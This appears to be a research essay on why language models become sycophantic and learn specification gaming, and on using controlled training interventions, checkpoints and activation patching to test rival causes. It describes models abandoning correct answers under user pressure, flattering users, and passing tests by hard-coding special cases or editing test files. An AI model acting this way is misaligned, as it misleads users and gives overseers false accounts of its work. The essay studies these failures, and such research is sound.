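# Targeted Interventions as Causal Tests of Why Sycophancy and Specification Gaming Arise

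## Sycophancy, specification gaming and the rival explanations of their origin

Sycophancy and specification gaming are two ways a language model can appear to succeed while failing the person who relies on it. Sycophancy is agreeing with, deferring to or flattering a user when the facts or the situation call for correction or qualification. Specification gaming is satisfying the stated measure of success without doing what its designers intended. Researchers have documented both in models released from 2023 to 2026, but disagree about which part of training produces them.

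*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of sycophancy. A user asked GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and the model correctly answered China. When the user expressed doubt and asked whether it was sure, without offering any evidence, GPT-4 apologised and switched to India. Newer models do this less often. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, and a false counter-claim changed 15–34%. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), the two models tested never adopted a wrong answer that the user pushed in more than 1,100 conversations with reasoning set to its maximum. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, still endorsed about 90% of users' personal choices, however long it reasoned.

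*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures specification gaming with coding tasks whose tests contradict the written task. In one example, the written task calls for a function that recognises prime numbers, but the researchers altered a test to require the wrong answer for 7. The instructions give the written task priority over the tests, so a model that follows them fails, while one that games the task passes by adding a line that returns "false" whenever the input is 7. On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered test. It passed 2.9% of the altered versions of shorter, single-file problems.

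Specification gaming is called reward hacking when it earns reward in training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any exploitation of a reward or measuring mechanism, including by models that have finished training.

### What exactly needs explaining

Agreement alone does not show sycophancy, since users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore have a grader first label the user's claim as valid, refuted, contested and so on. A response counts as a failure only if it does not correct a claim that needed correction.

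Sycophancy about facts also comes in two forms. Deference occurs when a claim in the prompt ("I think the answer is B") moves the model's answer before it has committed to one. Capitulation occurs when the model gives a correct answer but drops it after the user objects, as with the rice question. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures deference from the model's answer probabilities. The model's lead is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the claim's push is the amount by which it shrinks that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. A model can therefore switch less often than its predecessor because its lead is larger, even if the push is the same.

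The two forms may have different origins. Yao and colleagues found deference in every base model they tested, before any training as an assistant. Capitulation was largely absent from these pretrained models but appeared in every later checkpoint. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, disagree about capitulation. Across 30 model lineages, they found that both forms usually appear before assistant training. Their method may explain part of the conflict. They write the model's first answer for it, mostly on moral questions, and measure how much more often it abandons that answer under pressure. Yao and colleagues instead measure how often the model abandons correct answers it reached by itself.

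Gaming similarly needs to be separated into the exploit and the model's tendency to use it. An exploit is a flaw in a task, grader or environment that lets a model score well without doing the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, every model faced the same contradictory tests, yet GPT-5 passed 54% of one set while GPT-4.1 passed so few that the researchers had only 13 transcripts to classify. The tendency can also persist after the exploit is removed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed all traces of the solution from a set of hard repair tasks and blocked the network, and nearly every model still looked for the answer.

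The number of exploits found depends partly on which model searches for them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, calls a task hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference fix. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4 could hack 22.4% of 49 tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack 57.8% of the same tasks.

### What each stage of training optimises

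Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the model's weights on a very large body of text to make each actual next token (a word or piece of a word) more probable given the text before it. This objective favors truth and helpfulness only where they help predict the text. Many developers then add a mid-training phase on a smaller, cleaner mixture, which sometimes already includes instructions and answers.

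Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses to instructions. People write some of these examples, and stronger models write many of them. When a program can check the result, developers commonly keep only the attempts that pass, including any that passed by gaming the check.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these pairs to score responses, then train the policy, the language model itself, to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Its implicit reward for a response y is r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the policy in training, π₀ is a frozen reference copy and β sets the strength of the update. Training widens the gap in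 r between the chosen and the rejected response, so the model learns whatever tends to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones.

Preference data can be made without any person choosing between responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the DPO data behind OLMo 3, a model with a fully public training recipe. In 125,000 of its 260,000 pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the chosen response and a very small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected one, and the labels depended only on which model wrote each response. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

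Reinforcement learning with automatic graders, used mainly for mathematics and code, comes last. The model attempts a task, a program checks the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment that shows where this can go wrong. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success. The true reward, which the researchers withhold from training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle. Reward hacking is the case in which the proxy is 1 and the true reward is 0, and it earns the same reward in training as a real solution.

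### Where sycophancy might come from

One explanation is that models learn sycophancy from pretraining text. Writers tend to build on what others have just claimed, especially when the speaker is an expert, so a good predictor of text should do the same. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) develops this idea, finding that models also revise their answers towards positions attributed to third parties, particularly reliable ones. Factual sycophancy looks like the same habit with too much weight on the user. If so, base models should already defer, and an intervention that weakens deference to the user should also weaken the response to other sources.

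Sycophancy may also come from the examples used in SFT, since an assistant that thanks users for corrections and affirms their feelings is easy to imitate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open model families through training and found that the SFT checkpoint had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's sycophancy score on all three benchmarks. If this explanation is right, different examples should yield a different final model even if preference training stays the same. The explanation fits some kinds of sycophancy better than others. SFT sharply raised scores for validating users in personal matters, but in all three families the base model abandoned correct answers under rebuttal more often than the SFT checkpoint did.

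The most often repeated explanation of sycophancy is that human raters prefer agreement and preference training teaches models to agree. Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response a rater chose, although any single feature shifted the odds only slightly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker signal in three datasets, where the chosen response was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. If raters' preference for agreement causes sycophancy, sycophancy should rise during preference training, and training on data without that preference should prevent the rise. Sharma and colleagues noted, however, that the model they studied was already sycophantic when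 reinforcement learning began.

Blank and colleagues propose a less intuitive explanation, that a model picks up sycophancy from the models that generated its preference data. OLMo 3's capitulation rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although the data contained no explicit examples of capitulation. But Qwen3-32B, which generated many of the chosen responses, capitulates 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which generated the rejected ones. DPO could pick up that difference from responses on unrelated subjects. If so, swapping the two models' roles while keeping the same prompts should reduce sycophancy.

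The last candidate explanation, personal context, lies outside training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points by placing a matching profile of the user before the question. Removing the profile should undo the effect. Personal context can at most explain when a model agrees inappropriately, since the readiness to do so must already be in the weights. It therefore competes only partly with the other four explanations.

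### Where specification gaming might come from

The simplest explanation is opportunity. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn reward, so if an exploit exists, the model will eventually find it. Exploits often arise by accident. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a Xiaomi model, mentions that building a project with the reference fix in place can leave behind files that reveal the solution. If opportunity is the whole explanation, a model trained in a sealed environment should never learn to look for exploits. Gui's observations do not refute this, because the models he tested were trained elsewhere, possibly in environments that leaked.

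Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), who collected 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour in *AI Finds A Way*, distinguish gaming a training signal from breaking out of an environment's intended limits. Their example of the first is a household robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter and hides things in the wrong cupboards, which requires no bug in the house. If the fault is a misspecified reward, closing loopholes one at a time should achieve little. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated the repeated patching of rules and found that the outputs adapted to each patch's wording while the underlying exploit survived.

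A model may have learned to game before reinforcement learning began. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly in their puzzle environment, and only two learned to game it. They then gave the others SFT on 15,599 examples, about 1.2% of which contained gaming. Several of these models began gaming during the reinforcement learning that followed, two of them at peak rates of 80–90%. If gaming is learned this way, training on clean examples should protect a model even where the exploit stays open. Contamination on this scale is realistic. Rajan checked 873 passing attempts from a public training set, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. One of them skipped the exact path that the test examined.

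A fourth possible explanation is task difficulty. o4-mini, which wrote the examples for Khalifa and colleagues, occasionally gamed the puzzle when it could not find a solution, and in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gaming rose steadily with difficulty for most of the models and tasks. If difficulty causes gaming, making tasks easier should reduce it even when the exploit and the reward stay the same.

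Finally, the model may mistake its instructions for permission. Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-5 and o3 on one set of contradictory tasks, using prompts that all forbade changing the tests. When the prompts were loosely worded, both models gamed more than 85% of the tasks. A prompt telling them to stop and report flawed tests cut the rate to 1% for GPT-5 but only to 33% for o3, so misunderstanding seems to explain nearly all of GPT-5's gaming on these tasks and much less of o3's.

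Specification gaming evidently does not require training on the particular task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) documents frontier models gaming simple grid-world problems without such training.

### Each explanation calls for a different repair

The right remedy for sycophancy depends on its cause. If raters reward flattery, a developer should collect different judgments. If the trait comes from the models that wrote the training responses, new judgments would do little because each response looks harmless on its own, and the developer should use different models to write them. Neither step addresses a habit formed in pretraining. The same is true of specification gaming, where closing a loophole is quick and easy but doesn't help if the reward is at fault. Withdrawing a model, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in 2025, removes the symptom whatever the cause.

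Which explanation is correct also bears on who is responsible. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual account traces sycophancy to what people like, while theirs traces it to developers' choices about training data.

Developers often have to fix a problem before they know its cause. The MiMo team added training examples based on observed gaming, cleaned its environments and had an agent search them for further exploits until it could find none. Combining repairs is sensible engineering, but learning which explanation is right requires changing one suspected cause and leaving the others alone.

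| Behaviour | Suspected origin | Intervention that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Pretraining text | Change how the pretraining text treats claims and corrections | The base model defers less |
| Sycophancy | Assistant examples in SFT | Replace agreeable examples with ones that correct the user | The final model is less sycophantic after identical preference training |
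| Sycophancy | Raters' preference for agreement | Remove or relabel pairs in which raters chose mistaken agreement | Preference training no longer raises sycophancy |
| Sycophancy | Traits of the models that wrote the data | Keep the prompts and exchange the authors of chosen and rejected responses | Sycophancy falls |
| Sycophancy | Personal context at deployment | Add or remove the user's profile with the weights fixed | Inappropriate agreement rises or falls with the profile |
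| Gaming | Available exploit | Close the exploit before training and keep the reward | The model solves tasks honestly and does not look for other exploits |
| Gaming | Misspecified reward | Rewrite the reward and leave the environment as it is | Gaming stops, whereas closing single loopholes only moves it |
| Gaming | Earlier exposure to gaming | Filter gamed examples out of SFT and leave the exploit open | Gaming does not emerge in reinforcement learning |
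| Gaming | Tasks too hard to solve honestly | Train on easier tasks with the same exploit and reward | Gaming falls |
| Gaming | Instructions that seem to permit it | Forbid the shortcut explicitly, or offer a way to report a flawed task | Gaming falls to near zero |

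## What an intervention on training can and cannot prove

An intervention on training can show that an ingredient affects a behaviour in one pipeline without showing that the behaviour came from it. It still gives better evidence about causes than a comparison of finished models that developers happened to train differently.

### Changing one thing in a training run

These experiments rest on the idea that if X causes Y, then changing X in the right way changes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains how the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl made "in the right way" precise. In one of its examples, a barometer's reading is correlated with storms because air pressure affects both. Seeing the needle fall is therefore a reason to expect bad weather, but pushing it down by hand is not. Pearl writes the distribution of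 Y given that X is observed to be x as P(Y | X = x). He writes P(Y | do(X = x)) for the distribution Y would have if an outside action set X to x and left every other mechanism alone.

Comparisons between finished language models often reveal correlations without establishing their causes. Suppose the more sycophantic models had more preference training. Their developers may also have used different SFT examples, which could be responsible instead. To test whether a factor X affects sycophancy, a researcher can run preference training twice from the same SFT checkpoint, change X in only one run, and give both models the same prompts. The causal effect of changing X is the difference between the two rates of sycophancy. The encyclopedia entry defines this effect relative to a background, meaning the values of all the other causes, because the same change can have a large effect in one setting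 and almost none in another.

Woodward places four conditions on an intervention, and a training experiment can break any of them:

- The intervention must fix X completely. A filter that misses half of the flattering examples leaves X partly as it was.
- It must not affect Y by another route. The entry's example is a drug trial in which taking a pill helps patients even though the drug does nothing. In training, deleting 10,000 examples also makes the run shorter.
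- It must not stem from something that itself affects Y. A developer who reacts to complaints by changing the training data may rewrite the model's standing instructions in the same week.
- It must leave the other causes of Y alone, except those that lie on the path from X to Y.

The exception in the last condition matters when training happens in stages. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so replacing the SFT examples also changes those attempts. If the researcher keeps the reinforcement learning recipe the same and lets the attempts change, the experiment measures the total effect of the SFT examples. Replaying a fixed set of attempts would isolate the part of the effect that doesn't depend on changes in the attempts.

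X can affect Y by two routes whose effects cancel, so that changing X leaves Y the same. For example, a stage of training might increase both the lead and the push that Yao and colleagues measured, and so leave the rate of switching unchanged.

### Sufficient, necessary, contributing, original

Calling a training ingredient a cause of a behaviour can mean at least four things. The ingredient is sufficient if adding it to a pipeline that lacks it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. It contributes in a particular pipeline if changing it there changes the rate of the behaviour, even slightly. It is the origin of the behaviour in a particular model if the model first acquired the behaviour through it.

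An intervention alone rarely settles where a behavior originated, because it tests what a training ingredient can do, while a claim about origin concerns the history of one model. That claim also requires a measurement of the behavior from before the ingredient was introduced. If a base model already defers to users and preference training doubles the rate, the preference data contribute a great deal, but they amplify the deference rather than create it.

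The encyclopedia entry gives an example of a cause that was not necessary for its effect. One gunman shoots a victim dead while a second stands by who would have fired if the first had not. The victim would have died without the first gunman's shot, but that shot still killed him. If we hold fixed that the second gunman does not fire, the death depends on whether the first one does. Similarly, SFT may teach a model a behaviour that preference training would have taught it anyway. Deleting the SFT examples and rerunning all of the training would then change the behaviour little, even though it came from those examples. To see their effect, the researcher has to prevent preference training from teaching the same behaviour.

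Necessity and sufficiency also have formal definitions for causes and outcomes that are either present or absent. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that the outcome Y would not have occurred without the cause X, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that Y would have occurred with X, given that neither occurred. Both probabilities concern individual cases, and rates alone do not determine them. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) notes that in general one can only determine a range.

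### A worked example with two redundant causes

In a hypothetical example, a developer suspects that agreeable examples in SFT and preference labels that favour agreement make a model sycophantic. She trains four models, one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone, and measures how often each model endorses a user's mistaken claim.

| | Neutral preference labels | Labels that favour agreement |
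|---|---|---|
| Neutral SFT examples | 5% | 30% |
| Agreeable SFT examples | 30% | 32% |

Suppose she had started from the 32% model and removed one ingredient at a time. Replacing the agreeable SFT examples would have lowered the rate by 2 points, and so would neutralising the labels. From those two results alone, she might well have concluded that neither ingredient mattered and looked for the cause in the pretraining text. But removing both lowers the rate by 27 points, nearly seven times the sum of the single removals. Starting from the clean model, she would have found that adding either ingredient alone raises the rate by 25 points. The SFT examples therefore have no single effect, because they raise the rate by 2 points or by 25, depending on the labels.

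Either ingredient alone is therefore enough to produce most of the sycophancy, and neither is necessary when the other is present. The developer cannot tell from the four final rates which ingredient this model's sycophancy came from. If a checkpoint taken between SFT and preference training already scored about 30%, the developer would have good reason to say that it came from the SFT examples, even though deleting them barely changes the final rate.

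Geneticists face the same problem when a backup set of genes becomes active only if the main set fails. According to the encyclopedia entry, they can test for this by switching off the backup genes and varying the main ones, then doing the reverse. A developer can similarly vary the SFT examples while keeping the labels neutral, and vary the labels while keeping the SFT examples neutral.

Redundancy also occurs inside trained networks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes "backup heads", components that take over a task when researchers disable the one that normally does it. In one study it cites, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling the main component showed only about 30% of its effect.

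Removing components and restoring them can give different results. If either of two components is enough for the system to work (an OR gate), restoring one to a system that lacks both repairs it, but removing one from a system that has both has no effect. If the system needs both (an AND gate), removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one to a system that lacks both has no effect.

The invented example is close to an OR gate. Gaming in Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle looks more like an AND gate, at least for some of their models. Those models had an exploit available but began to use it only after SFT had included gamed examples. Researchers who only remove ingredients will tend to miss redundant causes, while those who only add ingredients one at a time will miss the ones that work jointly.

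Under the formal definitions, a small change in rates establishes little about how many individual answers an intervention would change. The full model endorsed a mistaken claim on 32% of prompts. Without the agreeable SFT examples, the share of those answers that would have been sound is at least 2/32, or about 6%, but it could be as high as 100%, because the mistaken claims that the retrained model endorses on 30% of prompts could be entirely different ones. When the developer removes both ingredients, the range narrows to between 27/32, or 84%, and 100%.

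A researcher can train a model both with and without an intervention, while a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. She can then give both models the same prompts and count the answers that differ. Some answers would change after any retraining, though, so she also needs to repeat the original training for comparison.

### From cure to cause

Now suppose the developer leaves both causes in place and adds a final round of training on examples in which the assistant politely corrects mistaken users. Real developers can make such synthetic data cheaply. In this invented case, the rate falls from 32% to 10%, which is eleven times the improvement she got from removing either cause.

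The lack of corrective examples caused the model's sycophancy only in a thin sense. Adding corrections changed the outcome, and on the interventionist account an omission can be a cause, as when a plant dies because a gardener failed to water it. However, the clean model reached 5% without any corrective examples. Their absence therefore explains why nothing held the sycophancy back, but not where it came from.

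| Result in the invented example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one ingredient: 32% to 30% | The ingredient contributes little while the other is present | Whether it could produce sycophancy by itself |
| Adding one ingredient to the clean pipeline: 5% to 30% | The ingredient is sufficient for most of the sycophancy | Whether a given model's sycophancy came from it |
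| Removing both ingredients: 32% to 5% | Together they account for 27 points in this pipeline | Which of them acted first, and the source of the remaining 5% |
| Adding corrective examples: 32% to 10% | The remedy works in this pipeline | The origin |

Doctors call the inference from cure to cause *ex juvantibus*, "from that which helps". *Serotonin and Depression* (Lacasse and Leo, 2005) uses aspirin to show how this inference can be wrong. Aspirin cures headaches, but a shortage of aspirin in the brain doesn't cause them. The paper criticizes advertising for SSRIs, antidepressants that act on the brain chemical serotonin. Drug companies had told consumers that these drugs correct a serotonin imbalance. There was no direct proof of this, so people often cited the drugs' efficacy as indirect support.

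Lacasse and Leo gathered two kinds of evidence against this. In some experiments, lowering serotonin did not consistently cause depression, and raising it sharply with L-tryptophan did not relieve it. In other trials, bupropion and reboxetine, which barely affect serotonin, worked as well as SSRIs. The experiments that changed serotonin test the suspected cause more directly. The drug comparisons mainly suggest that depression can be relieved in several ways, as in the sycophancy example, where both the corrective examples and a cleaner pipeline lower the rate. The article is two decades old and argues for one side, but the logical point does not depend on how the serotonin debate has gone since.

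The effect of a remedy is sometimes good evidence about the cause of a problem. If antacids relieve a patient's chest pain and nitrates do not, the doctor has some reason to suspect heartburn rather than angina, because the two conditions are expected to respond differently to these drugs. Most remedies for sycophancy don't help distinguish between possible causes in this way. For example, under almost every explanation of sycophancy, we would expect a model trained on examples of correction to correct people more often.

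### Removing parts one at a time

Even a perfectly clean removal can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of brain research to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. One of these methods is the lesion study, which examines what a brain can no longer do after damage to one area. In their version, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of a smaller group stopped some games but not others, which might suggest that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor".

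Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading". The transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, that one game happens to need in a way another does not. Better controls would not have helped, since the simulation was deterministic and each removal was complete and changed nothing else. The mistake is naming a part after whichever behaviour the experimenter chose to measure.

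Removing a batch of preference pairs may stop a model from capitulating on one sycophancy benchmark, but this doesn't prove that the pairs trained capitulation specifically. They may have trained a broader tendency, such as giving extra weight to the latest message, that the benchmark also picks up.

Jonas and Kording damaged a finished machine, whereas removing training data changes how a model is built, and the model may still learn the same behavior from the remaining data. In this respect training is more like a living brain, where healthy regions can take over from damaged ones. If removing data has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the data were harmless.

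### How a model produces a behaviour and how it learned it

Some researchers intervene on the trained model instead of on its training. Their main tool is activation patching, which copies activations (the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer) from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Researchers can copy activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it, which tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. They can also copy in the opposite direction, which tests whether the activations were necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other, and both hold only for the kinds of prompts the researchers used.

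Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to deference in *When Truth Is Overridden*. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and preceded each question with a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B". The suggested answer was always wrong, but on average the models chose it 63.7% of the time. The researchers then measured which answer each layer favoured in two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct. In Llama, the runs with and without the opinion were similar through the early layers, and the model began to favour the user's answer at around layer 19.

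For the causal test, the researchers chose the layer where the opinion changed the model's internal state most. The extended version of the paper, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), describes the procedure. They ran the plain question and saved the model's state at that layer, then ran the same question with the opinion attached and replaced its state there with the saved one. They reported that this cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, while copying the state from the opinion run into the plain run raised it to 47%.

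This is good evidence that the late-layer state carries the user's influence, but it explains less about how that influence works. The researchers patched Llama at layer 32 of 32, which replaces almost everything that determines the answer, so a large effect is close to guaranteed. The paper is also inconsistent about where the change peaks, giving layer 23 in one passage and layer 32 in another.

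*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher standard for claims about a circuit, a group of components that together produce a behaviour. Patching should restore the behaviour and ablation should destroy it. A simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

None of this is evidence about how Llama learned to defer. The "internal origins" of sycophancy in the paper's full title are places in a computation, and the researchers did not vary anything in training. A model that learned deference from pretraining text and one that learned it from raters' preferences could both shift towards the user in the same late layers, and patching would then give the same result in both.

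The same limit applies to *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026). Researchers trained simple classifiers to find components whose activity predicts sycophancy, then shifted that activity along the direction the classifiers found while the model was answering. A classifier's accuracy shows only that the activity contains information about sycophancy. Shifting the activity tests whether that information affects the answer, but it doesn't change the weights that training produced.

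The evidence about learning in the study by Wang and colleagues comes only from comparing how models behave. Three of their seven models, Pythia 6.9B, OPT 6.7B and Falcon 7B, are base models. When the user claimed a beginner's knowledge, Falcon chose the user's wrong answer 91% of the time, against 43% for Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct. This fits the finding of Yao and colleagues that deference appears before assistant training. But the comparison is only correlational, since Falcon and Qwen also differ in their data and ability.

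### Controls that a good test needs

Each of the following controls guards against a specific error. Few experiments have all of them, and some questions do not require every one.

- The comparison run should receive sham training. Any extra training changes a model somewhat, so if one model gets 5,000 corrective examples, the other should get 5,000 neutral ones in the same style and from the same writer. Where the intervention removes data, neutral data should fill the gap. Lacasse and Leo cite an analysis in which a placebo duplicated about 80% of the response to antidepressants, all of which the drugs might have got credit for in a trial without one.

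- Researchers should repeat each run with several random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the examples. Small effects are otherwise hard to tell from luck. With 1,000 separately drawn prompts per model, the standard error of the difference between 32% and 30% is about 2.1 points, slightly larger than the difference itself. About 4,300 prompts per model would bring it down to 1 point, but no number of prompts shows how much the rate varies from one training run to the next.

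- The suspected cause should come in graded doses, such as none, a quarter, half and all of the agreeable examples. Sycophancy that rises steadily with the dose is harder to put down to an accident of one run. A flat curve proves less than it seems to, because in the invented example it would run only from 30% to 32% as long as the preference labels favoured agreement.

- The effect should reverse. If removing an ingredient lowers the rate, putting it back should raise it again. This differs from label reversal, where a researcher exchanges the chosen and rejected responses. Reversed labels can actively teach disagreement, and so may work as a remedy even if the original labels did no harm.

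- The test should include unrelated abilities, and also cases in which the user is right. A model that contradicts everyone would score 0% for sycophancy, and so might one that has stopped giving usable answers. The 1,560 transistors that stopped every game are a reminder that breaking a machine also removes the behaviour under study.

- Most importantly, the rival explanations should predict different results. Deleting half of OLMo 3's preference pairs might reduce sycophancy whether the fault lay in the judgments or in the models that wrote the responses. Exchanging the two models' roles in the pairs that no judge compared is a sharper test, because it should reduce sycophancy only if the trait comes from those models.

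## Evidence gathered without retraining: checkpoints, labels and prompts

Retraining a language model with one thing changed is expensive, and few developers publish enough detail about their training for others to try it. Much of the evidence about where sycophancy comes from therefore involves no new training. Researchers test the intermediate versions that some developers release, examine the labels in preference datasets, or change the prompt of a finished model.

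### What a series of checkpoints can establish

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in training. If a developer releases one after every stage, anyone can ask them all the same questions and see when sycophancy appears. If the model already showed a behaviour when a stage began, that stage cannot have introduced it.

A rise during a stage is harder to interpret, because each stage changes several things at once. Between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, the data change from documents to conversations, many of them written by other models. The objective usually changes from predicting all of the text to predicting only the assistant's part. The chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, may also be new. Any of these changes could explain a rise in sycophancy. The stages also come in a fixed order, so the checkpoints don't show what preference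 training would do to a model that skipped SFT.

Early measurements disagreed about when sycophancy arises in training. As Yao and colleagues recount, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of their tests, about opinions on language-processing research, on OpenAI's base models. Those models were at most very slightly sycophantic, and only the later instruction-tuned ones clearly agreed with the user. The two sets of models came from different companies that had not published their training data, so outsiders could not determine why the results differed.

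### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Open training recipes make a better comparison possible. Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers have released checkpoints from each stage and nearly all of the training data. (Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining text is not public.) They used three benchmarks:

- In SycEval, the model answers a mathematical or medical question and then faces rebuttals, which escalate from simple disagreement to arguments with citations. The score is the rate at which it abandons correct answers for wrong ones.
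- In the opinion test by Perez and colleagues, users describe their background and beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view, so 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT consists of requests for personal advice and accounts of moral conflicts. The score is the share of responses that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

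| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
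| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Tülu 3's score on the opinion test after SFT was 92% of its score after preference training, the lowest ratio in the nine comparisons. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four involved OLMo 3. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged. This is good evidence that these three models did not become sycophantic mainly through preference training.

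The 92% figure somewhat overstates how much of the final sycophancy was present after SFT, because it includes agreement that even an unbiased model would show. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on the opinion test. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above that level after SFT and 42.0 points above it after preference training, so 83% of the final excess was present after SFT. OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint reached 85% of the final model's score but only 68% of its excess. OLMo 3's largest rise on this test, 11.7 points, came in the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatic graders.

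The result also depends on which checkpoints a researcher compares. SmolLM3 abandoned correct answers at a rate of 65.9% as a base model, 24.5% after mid-training and 53.4% after SFT. After SFT, the rate of this form of sycophancy was 12.5 points lower than in the base model but 28.9 points higher than in the mid-trained checkpoint that SFT started from.

Even a perfect series of checkpoints would not show what the preference labels could do by themselves. In the invented example of two redundant causes, the model endorsed 30% of mistaken claims after SFT and 32% after preference training. The SFT checkpoint had therefore already reached 94% of the final rate, even though the labels alone were enough to raise the rate from 5% to 30%. The figures from Yang and colleagues do not rule out that the preference labels would have made a neutral SFT model just as sycophantic.

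### Separating influence from firmness

Checkpoint scores also mix a suggestion's influence on the model (its push) with how sure the model already was (its lead). To separate the two, Yao and colleagues show multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and define

gap₀ = ln p₀(own answer) − ln p₀(suggested answer)

gap(s) = ln p(own answer | s) − ln p(suggested answer | s)

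push = gap₀ − gap(s)

where p₀ is the model's probability for an option before the suggestion s and p( · | s) is its probability afterwards. A flip, in which the suggested option becomes the model's answer, requires a push at least as large as gap₀.

Suppose a base model and its post-trained descendant both answer five questions correctly. A user's wrong suggestion cuts the correct answer's lead over the suggested answer by 2 in the base model and by 3 in the descendant, but the descendant's leads were four times as large to begin with. No third answer is close enough to matter.

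| Question | Base model's lead | Flips at a push of 2? | Descendant's lead | Flips at a push of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | Yes | 1.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | Yes | 3.2 | No |
| 3 | 1.5 | Yes | 6.0 | No |
| 4 | 2.5 | No | 10.0 | No |
| 5 | 4.0 | No | 16.0 | No |

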